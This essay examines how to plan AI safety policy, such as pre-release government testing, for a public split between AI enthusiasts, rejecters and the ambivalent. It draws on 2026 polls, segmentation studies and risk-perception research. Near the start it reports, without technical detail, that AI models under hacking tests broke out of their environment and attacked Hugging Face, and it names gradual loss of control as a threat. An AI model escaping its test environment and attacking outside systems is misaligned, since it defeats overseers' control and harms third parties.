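# Governing advanced AI when the public is divided between enthusiasts and rejecters

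## What it means to plan AI policy for a divided public

AI safety policy consists of the laws, standards and commitments that governments and companies adopt to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Most of it applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. It also depends on the public, who elect the lawmakers, use the products and live beside the data centres. Some people welcome AI, some want nothing to do with it, and many are torn. Planning for a divided public means writing rules that still work when these groups react differently, and defending the rules in terms each group can follow.

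*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) works through three examples of the serious harms at issue: synthetic media that mislead voters, AI-aided attacks on critical infrastructure, and a gradual loss of control to AI systems that make decisions in people's place. Biological attacks are another common worry. A small case of lost control has already occurred. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The immediate damage was limited, but the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more harm.

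Suppose a government must decide on a safety rule in a country where some people use AI every day and others want it stopped. The rule is of the kind that Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier developer Anthropic, called for after that incident. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that he wants every model above a certain level of capability to undergo government testing before release. The rule would not ban any model in advance.

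An enthusiast, who judges AI good on the whole and wants it developed or used widely, will tend to see a rule requiring tests as a delay that somebody has to justify. A rejecter, who judges AI bad on the whole and wants it stopped, tightly limited or kept out of their own life, can see the same rule as official approval of a product that should not exist. People in the ambivalent middle, who see both large benefits and large risks or have no settled view, may well like the idea of testing and want to know who runs the tests and who pays for them.

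Rejecters also differ among themselves, and some of their reasons have little to do with safety. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun's description of "AI populists," who see AI as a project that billionaires are pushing onto an unwilling public and do not much care whether a chatbot is useful to them. According to the essay, most people probably do not hold such a developed worldview, but passing a safety test does not address the objections of those who do.

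### The assumption of a single public

Much writing about the future of AI treats "society" as a single actor that will adapt, panic or demand regulation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises two well-known scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence to AI systems step by step, for this reason. Jedlička thinks both reduce people to "relatively static onlookers". He expects opposed blocs to form: "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and an anti-AI movement among those who lose work or autonomy to it. He argues from social theory and from precedents such as the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, and attaches no probabilities to his blocs. His paper therefore gives planners more reason to stop assuming a single public reaction than to expect any particular conflict.

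Bernardi and colleagues observe that society typically adapts to the risks of a new technology over time, as Britain did with road accidents and smoking. They add that adaptation usually takes planning, and that speed limits and safety campaigns helped to reduce pedestrian deaths. Enthusiasts are already used to AI, but if the government passed the testing rule quietly and waited for everyone else to adjust, rejecters might never do so. People in the middle would first hear about the rule from its critics. Some protective measures also need rejecters' cooperation. The measures that Bernardi and colleagues list include AI-enhanced cyber defence, which involves organisations installing more AI, and checks that social media accounts belong to humans, which could annoy both enthusiasts and rejecters.

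A government that expects the public to panic will hide information. But keeping failed tests secret would give rejecters proof of a cover-up, deprive enthusiasts of information about the products they use, and leave the middle no grounds for trusting the tests that models passed. Expecting panic is not absurd. A commenter on Holly Elmore's essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* predicts that people will overreact to AI risk, since they seem to mind deaths caused by self-driving cars much more than deaths caused by human drivers. But American opinion in late 2026 does not look like panic. In the AP-NORC poll behind Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent chose "too fast", but the respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

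The belief that a disaster will make everyone demand regulation is most common among people who work on AI safety. They call such an event a "warning shot", meaning a limited failure that alerts people before a worse one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as common to predict that a "Chernobyl moment" will bring about global cooperation. A planner who believed this would draft the testing rule and wait for a disaster before proposing it.

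*Preparing for a warning shot* points out that governments are often reactive by design, and that after a visible failure officials can respond to something that happened instead of something that might. It also warns that nothing guarantees a good response. Elmore is more sceptical, arguing that people recognise a warning only if somebody has already taught them what it would mean. Elmore imagines an AI in charge of intensive-care machines that kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad firmware update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has stopped following the story, and some who still follow it are debating whether the patients should have been on life support at all.

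That scenario is invented, but the events of July 2026 partly matched it, at least in how companies and campaigners reacted. Safety advocates saw the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that worse would come once open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, caught up with the models that carried it out. Hugging Face drew the opposite lesson, because it had detected the intrusion with a Chinese open-weight model after a closed model refused to help. Within days, as Perrigo recounts, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI for cyber defence. The wider public was also divided. In October, Americans split 57 to 42 on whether AI is bad or good for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

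Covid-19 offers a larger precedent. *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 page from If Anyone Builds It accompanying a book against building superintelligent AI, notes that even a pandemic that may have begun with a laboratory leak did not lead to a ban on the riskiest virus research. The page suggests that the issue may have become harder to settle because it became political.

Waiting for public demand also works only if that demand leads to law. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and contrasts this with a federal policy that was removing barriers for the industry. *Strategic Preemption* gives a reason not to wait that doesn't depend on public opinion. In its model of a race between developers, a disaster harms the leader and the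 follower equally, so the risk of one doesn't make leading less attractive relative to following, and the pressure to deploy first remains. Only a change in the payoffs, for instance through legal liability, would relieve that pressure.

### Use, judgement, regulation and party

To learn who would accept the testing rule, a government has to consider four facts about each person separately: whether they use AI, whether they think it is good or bad for society, whether they want it regulated, and which party they support. Commentators often infer one of these from another, and are often wrong.

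A bookkeeper might use a chatbot every working day to draft letters and check spreadsheets, yet judge AI bad for society because she thinks it will destroy jobs like hers and make surveillance cheaper. She might want the government to test powerful models before release but vote against a ban, because she hopes AI will help to find new medicines and doubts that other countries would stop. A survey about use would count her as an enthusiast and a survey about society would count her as a rejecter, but neither would show that she supports government testing.

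There are other people like her. In the same ABC News poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 50 percent called it good for them personally, so at least 7 percent must have given both answers. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys mostly from North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) note more generally that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act.

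Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025 and found strong support for regulation in every country. Support rose with the risk that people saw in AI but did not vary with their left-right political position. Respondents also compared pairs of hypothetical rules, and even the features they liked less, such as private self-regulation, scored above the midpoint of the rating scale. This is encouraging for the testing rule, though respondents could agree that AI "requires regulation" without accepting the trade-offs of a real rule.

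Party affiliation can correlate with one of these attitudes and not with another. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026. That gap does not show that the parties differ as much in their support for testing, so planners who want to measure that support have to ask about it separately.

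### Three technologies that lost trust

The public has been divided over technologies before. In a July 2026 Project Syndicate essay reprinted in The Manila Times, Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, argued that genetically modified food, vaccines and nuclear power show how a technology loses public trust.

Scientists make genetically modified food by altering the DNA of a crop or animal directly, for example to make a plant resist insects. The public had high confidence in biotechnology in the early 1990s, but by the end of the decade European countries were considering bans. According to Woods, only 27 percent of Americans thought genetically modified food was safe in 2020, compared with roughly 88 percent of scientists in a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

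Wide uptake of a vaccine also protects people who have not received it. Woods reports that 64 percent of Americans called vaccination extremely important in 2001, and 40 percent did in 2024. This decline became partisan. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) found that 67 percent of Republicans and 27 percent of Democrats were concerned about serious adverse effects from vaccines, while the two parties were equally worried about AI turning against humanity.

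Nuclear power stations supply steady electricity but carry a small risk of an accident that contaminates land far beyond the site. Woods writes that after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, public opposition led the German government to shut all of the country's plants. The German anti-nuclear movement was already decades old, so the accident strengthened existing opposition, much as one would expect from Elmore's argument.

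Woods argues that in each of these cases, most people cannot evaluate the technical evidence, so they judge the institutions behind it. They ask whether a technology seems safe, whether it benefits society, and whether those who sell and regulate it behave responsibly. Confidence in vaccines fell more because people came to believe that companies put profit first and regulators served the industry than because of new science. Woods sees the same suspicions growing about AI, and warns that citizens who stop trusting government take their cues from the groups they identify with. She proposes stronger public institutions, which technology companies should help to build instead of undermining.

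The argument is persuasive about acceptance but weaker about regulation. Woods says that distrust tends to produce demands for stricter rules, but in the seven-country survey, neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted support for regulating AI. Dreksler and colleagues likewise found that the public supports AI governance but has only low to middling trust in the companies and governments that would carry it out. People seem able to want AI regulated while doubting the regulators. Better institutions also would not win over rejecters who object to what AI is for.

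### Five questions for any comparison with AI

None of the three technologies is similar enough to AI for planners to assume its lessons apply. Five questions help them decide which lessons do.

1. Can a person avoid the technology? A shopper can leave modified food on the shelf if a label identifies it, and a patient can refuse a vaccine, sometimes at the cost of a job or a school place. Nobody can decline a reactor's fallout. AI falls on both sides of this line, since anyone can ignore a chatbot but not the software with which an employer sorts job applications, or an attack on the power grid.

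2. Who bears the risk? Economists call a cost that one person's choice imposes on others an externality. Side effects of a vaccine fall on the person who takes it, while refusing it can expose other people to infection. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and suffered the break-in anyway, which puts severe AI harm closer to the reactor than to the food on the shelf.

3. Are the benefits visible? A vaccine that works leaves nothing to see. The first modified crops mostly helped farmers, so shoppers had little to set against their doubts. Daily users of AI can see what they gain, but only 34 percent of Americans in the ABC News poll saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

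4. Can the decision be reversed? A government can withdraw a vaccine or close a reactor, although the waste remains. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, tracing and destroying every copy is almost impossible. Jedlička describes a slower kind of lock-in, in which sunk costs and organisational routines make an early choice hard to undo even when nothing technical prevents it.

5. How fast does the technology change? A reactor runs for decades on much the same design. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) documents a significant shift in public acceptance of AI between 2022 and 2023 alone, while the European Union needed from 2021 to 2024 to turn its proposed AI Act into a final law. The testing rule would face the same difficulty from the technical side. As the cost of training a model to a given capability falls, a threshold fixed at today's level would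 reach ever smaller developers and, Bernardi and colleagues suggest, perhaps one day individual citizens.

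## Measuring how people divide over AI

Americans split 57–42 over whether AI is bad or good for society. This could reflect two hostile camps with hardly anyone between them, a spectrum with most people near the centre and leaning slightly one way, or several groups with different worries that look like two only because the pollster offered two answers. A government planning the testing rule would want to know which is true. If there are two camps, it would have to broker a deal between them. If opinion lies on a spectrum, a modest change to the rule could win over many people near the centre. If there are several groups, the government might need to defend the same rule differently to each.

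Pollsters cannot tell these cases apart by asking one question with two possible answers. They can distinguish them better by asking how strongly people hold their views, offering a middle answer, looking for patterns across many questions, and surveying the same people again later.

### The polls of autumn 2026

ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) found the 57–42 split in a poll of 2,545 American adults conducted on 9–13 October, with a margin of error of plus or minus two points. According to ABC News, 17 percent called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2 percent called it "extremely" good. About 40 percent on each side chose a milder answer, so roughly four in five Americans avoided both ends of the scale. This pattern does not fit issue polarization, in which opinion gathers at two opposed ends.

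The two extremes are very unequal in size, though. When the pollsters asked about AI's effect on respondents personally, 15 percent again said "extremely" bad and only 3 percent said "extremely" good. Public meetings and letters tend to attract people with strong views, so an official who judged opinion from them would hear from few enthusiasts and might conclude that the country had none.

Sixty-three percent of Democrats called AI bad for society, compared with 58 percent of independents and 47 percent of Republicans. Adults under 30 were more likely to say so (65 percent) than those in their thirties (59 percent) or those 40 and older (53 percent). The party gap depended on the risk. Majorities of every party saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but 66 percent of Democrats and only 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality.

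The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September, covered the pace of AI development and priorities for government instead. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Among all adults, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Around eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to protecting American workers and to keeping AI under human control. The parties hardly differed on these priorities or on promoting innovation, but they diverged on limiting environmental harm and on competing with other countries. A minister who defended the testing rule as a way to keep AI under human control would therefore start from common ground, unlike one who defended it as a way to beat foreign rivals.

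### How much party accounts for

The 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans accounts for little of the disagreement. If we score each person 1 for "bad" and 0 for "good", and treat the three party groups as equal thirds of the public for simplicity, the overall share saying "bad" is (0.63 + 0.58 + 0.47) / 3 = 0.56.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For a yes-or-no answer with share p it equals p(1 − p), which here comes to 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.246. The part that lies between the parties is the average squared distance of the three party shares from 0.56:

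(0.07² + 0.02² + 0.09²) / 3 = 0.0045

Differences between parties account for only 1.8 percent of the disagreement (0.0045 divided by 0.246). The other 98 percent is among people of the same party. Guessing "bad" for every American would be right 56 percent of the time, and guessing "good" for Republicans and "bad" for everyone else would raise that only to 58 percent.

The party gap could still do harm, even though the figure is small. Calculations with yes-or-no answers produce low percentages even when groups differ a good deal. If 90 percent of Democrats, 50 percent of independents and 10 percent of Republicans said "bad", party would account for only 43 percent of the variance. Politicians also respond to the majority among their own voters, and of the 63 and 47 percent figures, one is above half and the other below. The result holds for one question in one month, and the same calculation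 for economic inequality gives about 6 percent.

The figure also does not show that the public is unpolarized. Partisan sorting means that opinion lines up with party, and even without it, each party could contain two bitterly opposed camps. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025, describes AI as "not a polarized issue" in a passage about partisan differences. Planners should treat such statements as claims about party until somebody has examined the full distribution of answers.

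One reason for the weak link may be that neither party has clearly won the public's trust on AI. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 49 percent of respondents said they trusted neither party to handle AI, the highest share for any of thirteen issues. The share for immigration was 24 percent.

### Wording, timing and the middle answer

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46 percent of respondents viewed AI favourably and 45 percent unfavourably. Its interviews took place on 1–5 October, only days before the ABC poll, in which "bad" led "good" by 15 points.

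The gap between the two polls probably reflects their different questions rather than a collapse in opinion within a week. Navigator asked for people's view of AI, while ABC asked about its effect on society. In the ABC poll, "good" trailed by 15 points when respondents judged AI's effect on society but led by one point when the same respondents judged its effect on them personally. That 16-point shift happens to equal the gap between the two polls.

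Timing could also explain some of the gap. A month earlier, Navigator had found 42 percent favourable and 51 percent unfavourable, much closer to the ABC result. President Trump held a summit with technology executives between the two Navigator surveys. Among men aged 55 and over, net favourability rose by 22 points in that month but ended only two points above its December 2025 level, which looks more like recovery from a dip than a lasting change of view.

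Offering a middle answer changes the results even more. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 52 percent of respondents chose the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, again with an "equally" option. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a similar question about the next ten years, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has one about feelings about AI.

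| Poll, all 2026 | What people judged | Positive | Middle or unsure | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October | Their view of AI | 46% | about 9% | 45% |
| ABC News, October | Effect on society | 42% | about 1% | 57% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Impact on society over 20 years | 16% | 44% | 40% |
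| Gallup | More harm or more good | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Pew Research Center, June | More excited or more concerned | 9% | 37% | 52% |

When people could choose a middle answer, between 9 and 18 percent gave a positive one. The negative share was also lower than in the ABC poll, but by much less. Many of the 42 percent who called AI good for society would probably have said "both" if they could.

Annenberg's question comes closest to showing how American opinion is distributed. From most positive to most negative, its five answers drew 8, 10, 35, 18 and 21 percent, and another 8 percent were unsure. The largest group chose the middle answer, a smaller but sizeable group chose "very negative", and few chose the most positive answer. Americans in 2026 were therefore neither split into two camps nor spread evenly across the range.

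Even that picture may not hold in other polls. Napolitan News Service (2025) published a December 2025 poll that asked registered voters whether programs "like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. Fifteen percent said "very good" and 16 percent said "very bad." Naming a familiar product may have made respondents think of its satisfied users, but opinion may also have changed in the ten months between this poll and ABC's later one.

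People who answer "equally good and bad" may feel both hope and worry strongly, or they may not care. Asking about hope and worry separately helps tell these groups apart. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 68 percent of people in an international survey were optimistic and 61 percent were worried, so at least 29 percent were both. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University survey, summarised in EMARKETER's *Consumer concern is drowning out AI excitement*, 80 percent of Americans were concerned and 35 percent were excited, so at least 15 percent were both. People with both feelings may listen to an argument about the testing rule that indifferent people would ignore.

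### Trends and young adults

Two long-running American survey questions show different trends in opinion about AI. Gallup found that 40 percent of respondents said AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. On Pew Research Center's question, the share more concerned than excited jumped from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT spread, then barely moved, at 51, 50 and 52 percent in the next three surveys. Depending on which series it used, a newspaper could truthfully report either that Americans soured on AI in 2026 or that their views had not changed. It is safest for planners to compare a question's results only with earlier results from the same question.

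The evidence on young American adults is more consistent. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. The 2026 increase was the largest of any age group. The share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent over the same year. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over.

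Young people are familiar with the AI they are rejecting. Among adults under 50, 57 percent used ChatGPT, compared with 28 percent of older adults. Governments have no basis in these figures for expecting acceptance to grow as people raised on chatbots replace their elders.

The age pattern is different in Britain. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) surveyed 2,911 British adults in December 2025 and found that concern rose with age, from 63 percent among 18- to 24-year-olds to 78 percent among those aged 55 and over. Small samples are another reason to be cautious about results by age. Annenberg's figure for young Americans who expected a negative impact fell from 53 to 47 percent between spring and summer, but each figure is based on about 220 people and could be off by about nine points.

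### Finding groups with latent class analysis

Latent class analysis is a statistical method that sorts survey respondents into groups by their pattern of answers. It can show whether the people who fear for their jobs are also the ones who fear for their privacy, which percentages for separate questions cannot. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) applied the method to 5,255 Americans whom Pew had surveyed in August 2024. The paper mainly examines whether views of AI go together with views of dangerous driving, but its sorting of the public is useful on its own.

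The first step was to choose nine questions. Six asked how concerned people were about a particular risk, such as biased decisions, impersonation or job losses, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The other three asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough.

The method supposes that the public consists of some number of hidden classes. Each class k has a size, πₖ, and its own probability of giving each answer to each question. It also assumes local independence, meaning that within a class the answers have nothing more to do with one another. Once we know that a woman belongs to the most alarmed class, hearing that she fears for her privacy should not help us guess whether she fears for jobs. The probability of a full set of nine answers is then a sum over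 the classes:

P(answers) = Σₖ πₖ × ρₖ₁ × ρₖ₂ × … × ρₖ₉

Here ρₖ₁ is the probability that a member of class k gives this person's answer to question 1, and so on up to question 9.

An invented case with two classes and two questions shows how the sorting works. Class A contains 60 percent of the public, and its members are extremely concerned about privacy with probability 0.9 and about jobs with probability 0.7. In class B, the other 40 percent, both probabilities are 0.1. The chance that a randomly chosen person belongs to A and is extremely concerned about both is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.378. For B it is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.004. Someone who is extremely concerned about both therefore has a 99 percent chance of belonging to A.

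Nobody knows the real sizes and probabilities in advance, so a computer starts from random guesses. It calculates how likely each respondent is to belong to each class, uses the result to improve the guesses, and repeats until the fit stops improving. A single run can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so Rafe and colleagues used 500 random starting points.

The researchers chose four classes after comparing models with one to seven classes on a score that rewards close fit and penalises complexity. The score kept improving up to seven classes, but the gains shrank after four. The five-class model also contained a class with only 1.5 percent of the sample, below the researchers' 5 percent minimum.

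The largest class, which the researchers call Concerned Pragmatists (42.8 percent), mostly answered "very concerned" to all six risks. The Extreme Alarm class (29.1 percent) mostly answered "extremely concerned", and the Moderate Skeptics (17.5 percent) mostly answered "somewhat concerned". The remaining 10.6 percent, labelled AI Ambivalent, gave scattered answers, and for any given risk about half of them had little or no concern. The label is a little confusing, since they are the least worried people in the study.

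None of these classes is truly enthusiastic. Even among the AI Ambivalent, only 44 percent were more excited than concerned, and 38 percent trusted AI with important decisions. The choice of questions may partly explain this, since six of the nine asked only about risks, so hopeful people had little chance to show it. But Rafe and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bao and colleagues, with American data from 2020, that asked about benefits too. None of its five segments was purely positive either.

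Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans form qualitatively distinct groups rather than varying along a single scale. The same four classes reappeared when they left out any one question, which supports the grouping. But three of the classes, which together make up 89 percent of the sample, differ mainly in whether people are somewhat, very or extremely concerned. Dividing a continuous scale into steps would give much the same result, and a latent class model produces classes whether or not the population contains any. Local independence also failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. The researchers attribute this to shared answer formats and do not think it invalidates the classes, but it means people within a class still differ systematically.

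Results also depend on the date of the survey. In August 2024, Republicans had slightly higher odds than Democrats of belonging to the Extreme Alarm group, the reverse of the party gap in the 2026 polls.

### Grouping people by their values

When researchers group people by their answers about AI, the groups are bound to differ on AI. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) raise this problem in *Conditional Values* and address it by sorting people into eleven profiles using 243 survey items, none of them about AI. They then look at whether the members of each profile think AI is good or bad for humanity. Their provisional data, covering 40,960 people in 24 country samples, come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and science.

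The profiles differed little, and Flanders and Nungsari write that none of them "is an AI camp". Favourable answers ranged from 49.1 percent among "religious social traditionalists" to 62.2 percent among "secular private-choice individualists". Religion did not explain the gap, since three other religious profiles were above 60 percent. Differences between profiles accounted for 0.70 percent of the variance in individual answers, even less than party did in the American example.

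The percentages cover only the 33,803 people who called AI good or bad, and leave out 4,730 who said they had not heard of it. The profiles are also somewhat unstable, since different settings in the sorting procedure put many people in different groups. The main result still held when the researchers rebuilt the profiles with equal numbers from each country, with the share of variance staying at about 1 percent or below. Values are still relevant, because the belief that science and technology make the world better was the strongest single predictor of a favourable answer. But that belief doesn't divide people along the same lines as their other values.

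The American study had a similar result. Age, sex, income, party and the other background characteristics that Rafe and colleagues tried did little to predict a person's class. The clearest exception was that men had about twice the odds of women of being in the least worried class rather than the Concerned Pragmatists. People seem to disagree about AI more within social groups than between them. A government cannot identify its rejecters from census data and has to ask people about AI directly.

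Stone sorted the British public into six "mindsets" by how concerned and excited people were, whom they expected to win and lose, and whether they thought change was too fast. He reports that these mindsets predict policy views better than any single demographic, which is unsurprising because the mindsets already include opinions about AI. The survey's simpler figures are more informative. Overall, 69 percent were concerned and 19 percent excited. About 38 percent of all adults were "much more" concerned, while about 6 percent were much more excited. As in the United States, strong concern was more common than strong excitement.

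Some segmentations include enthusiasts. Flanders and Nungsari cite a 2024 study by Shum and Lau that divided people by their attitudes to AI into enthusiasts, skeptics and the indecisive. Segmentations have variously produced three, four, five, six and eleven groups, so there is little reason to think that any of these is the true number. The groups can help a government draft explanations for different audiences, but it should not treat them as a count of who is for and against AI.

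### What to measure repeatedly

For the testing rule, a short set of questions asked in the same words each time would be more useful than another typology. The first should ask whether people think AI is good or bad for society, and a separate question should ask about its effect on them personally. Another should ask about the rule itself and mention a drawback, such as later access to new models.

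Measuring how strongly people feel about AI requires answers at both ends of the scale. The labels for those ends must stay the same, since "very" and "extremely" are not interchangeable. A person can strongly oppose AI and still be open to evidence, so surveys need a separate question to identify moralized opposition, which people say no evidence would change.

Surveys can easily obscure how many people are neither enthusiasts nor rejecters. A government surveying opinion on AI should offer a middle answer and report it separately from "not sure". It should also ask about hope and worry in separate questions, so that it can distinguish people who are torn from people who are indifferent.

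Survey questions about behaviour show whom a rule would affect. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of American adults had used at least one major AI tool and 27 percent used AI every day. Fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on matters such as loans or parole without human supervision. In Navigator Research's October survey, 35 percent of people with an unfavourable view of AI used it. Among heavy users in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 29 percent expected AI to harm the country, 29 percent expected it to benefit the country, and 63 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Surveys should also record whether people have refused AI, for instance by switching off an AI feature or leaving a service because of one.

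Salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other public issues, is harder to judge from the polls. Navigator found that 83 percent of Americans were hearing news about AI, but that doesn't show whether they would vote on it. Someone may call AI extremely bad and still choose a candidate based on food prices. Pollsters can measure salience better by asking people to rank AI against the cost of living, health care and immigration.

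Interviewing the same people again makes these measurements more reliable, because changes in the sample can't be mistaken for changes of mind. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July 2026. Their two answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. Opinions were fairly stable but far from fixed, and some of the movement surely came from careless answers. Across the two full samples, the share expecting a negative impact hardly changed, so a government tracking only that question would have missed the rise in opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas, from 49 to 61 percent over the same four months. That rise was just as large among the people interviewed both times.

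## Finding out why people embrace or reject a technology

Two people may tell a pollster that AI is bad for society. One fears that somebody will use a model to attack the power grid, and the other thinks it is wrong for machines to do work that belongs to people. The testing rule might reassure the first but not the second.

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why people reject a technology: it frightens them, it clashes with their group's values, they distrust the people who run it, or they think it is wrong regardless of its effects. Several can apply to the same person, but a government can check each explanation's predictions before deciding how to respond.

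### Dread, unfamiliarity and benefit

By the 1970s, engineers could show that nuclear power killed far fewer people than driving, yet much of the public feared it more. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and other psychologists studied that fear instead of trying to correct it. Their approach, the psychometric paradigm, measures perceived risk with rating scales. In a 1978 study, they had Americans rate 30 activities and technologies on qualities such as whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether its effects are immediate, and whether one accident could kill many people.

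The ratings fell into two clusters, dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards scored high on dread if they seemed uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic, and high on unfamiliarity if they seemed new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to take effect. Nuclear power scored high on both. An accident could kill many people who had never agreed to the risk, and nobody can see radiation or tell whether it will cause a cancer twenty years later. In a comparison Slovic published in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th.

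If the psychometric paradigm is right, opposition to a technology should depend more on how dreaded and unfamiliar it is than on how many people it kills, and should weaken as people gain control over it or get used to it. A government could test this by asking people to rate AI uses for dread and unfamiliarity, then checking whether the ratings predict which uses they want restricted. A model that breaks out of its test environment would presumably rate high on both, and a spelling checker would rate low.

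People usually see technologies they consider risky as less beneficial too, as Brauner, Glawe and colleagues explain in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In reality, useful technologies are often dangerous, since few people would tolerate a dangerous technology that had no use. Slovic and others attribute this pattern of judgement to an "affect heuristic", in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from one overall feeling about it. When the researchers told participants only that a technology was highly beneficial, many then judged it less risky too. Publicity about AI helping doctors could therefore make people think AI is safer without giving them any evidence about its safety.

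To apply the paradigm to AI, Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans to judge short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards". Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4 percent of the variation in how positively people viewed the developments, and whether people expected them to happen made no significant difference. The percentage is so high partly because averaging over many people removes differences between individuals. Respondents also gave all their ratings in one sitting, so a general liking or dislike could have influenced every answer, as the affect heuristic would predict.

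*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) compares the German public with 119 academic AI experts who rated the same statements.

| Average rating, from −100 to +100 | AI experts | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Even the experts did not view these developments positively on average, perhaps because the list included grim ones like AI considering humans a threat. Experts thought AI was more likely to improve health than the public did, but also more likely to favour certain groups of people. The public gave higher odds to AI destroying humanity or escaping human control.

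The experts and the public also weighed risk differently. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks in the experts' overall judgements and about twice as much in the public's. But the weights are not what separates the two groups. The equation that Brauner and colleagues fitted to the public's answers is roughly:

value = −3.6 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

With the public's own averages for risk and benefit, this gives −20. With the experts' averages and the public's weights, it gives about 0, slightly above the experts' own score. The experts' higher average for benefit accounts for about 14 points of the 20-point difference, and their lower average for risk accounts for about 6.

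The calculation assumes that beliefs about risk and benefit cause the overall judgement, and the affect heuristic gives some reason to doubt that. The experts were also mostly men, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51 for the public, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result gives a government reason to doubt that safety tests alone will win people over, because the testing rule lowers risk, while most of the gap seems to come from people who do not see what AI is good for.

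### Five qualities that make an AI use acceptable

People can object to a use of AI that they do not consider dangerous. To find out what else bothers them, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, listed 100 ways to use or treat AI, including using it as a companion and in courts. They used a pilot study to narrow twelve possible moral considerations to the five that best predicted people's judgements: whether the use is risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduces accountability.

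In the main study, each of 589 Americans saw 12 of the uses, ticked the qualities that applied to each, and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest average rating, 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant had the highest, 6.01. The researchers then predicted each use's average rating with a model fitted to the other 99. The five qualities explained 91.4 percent of the variation between uses, while risk and benefit alone explained 69.6 percent. The other qualities capture objections that risk and benefit miss. For example, 97 percent of those who judged a romantic relationship with an AI robot called it unnatural.

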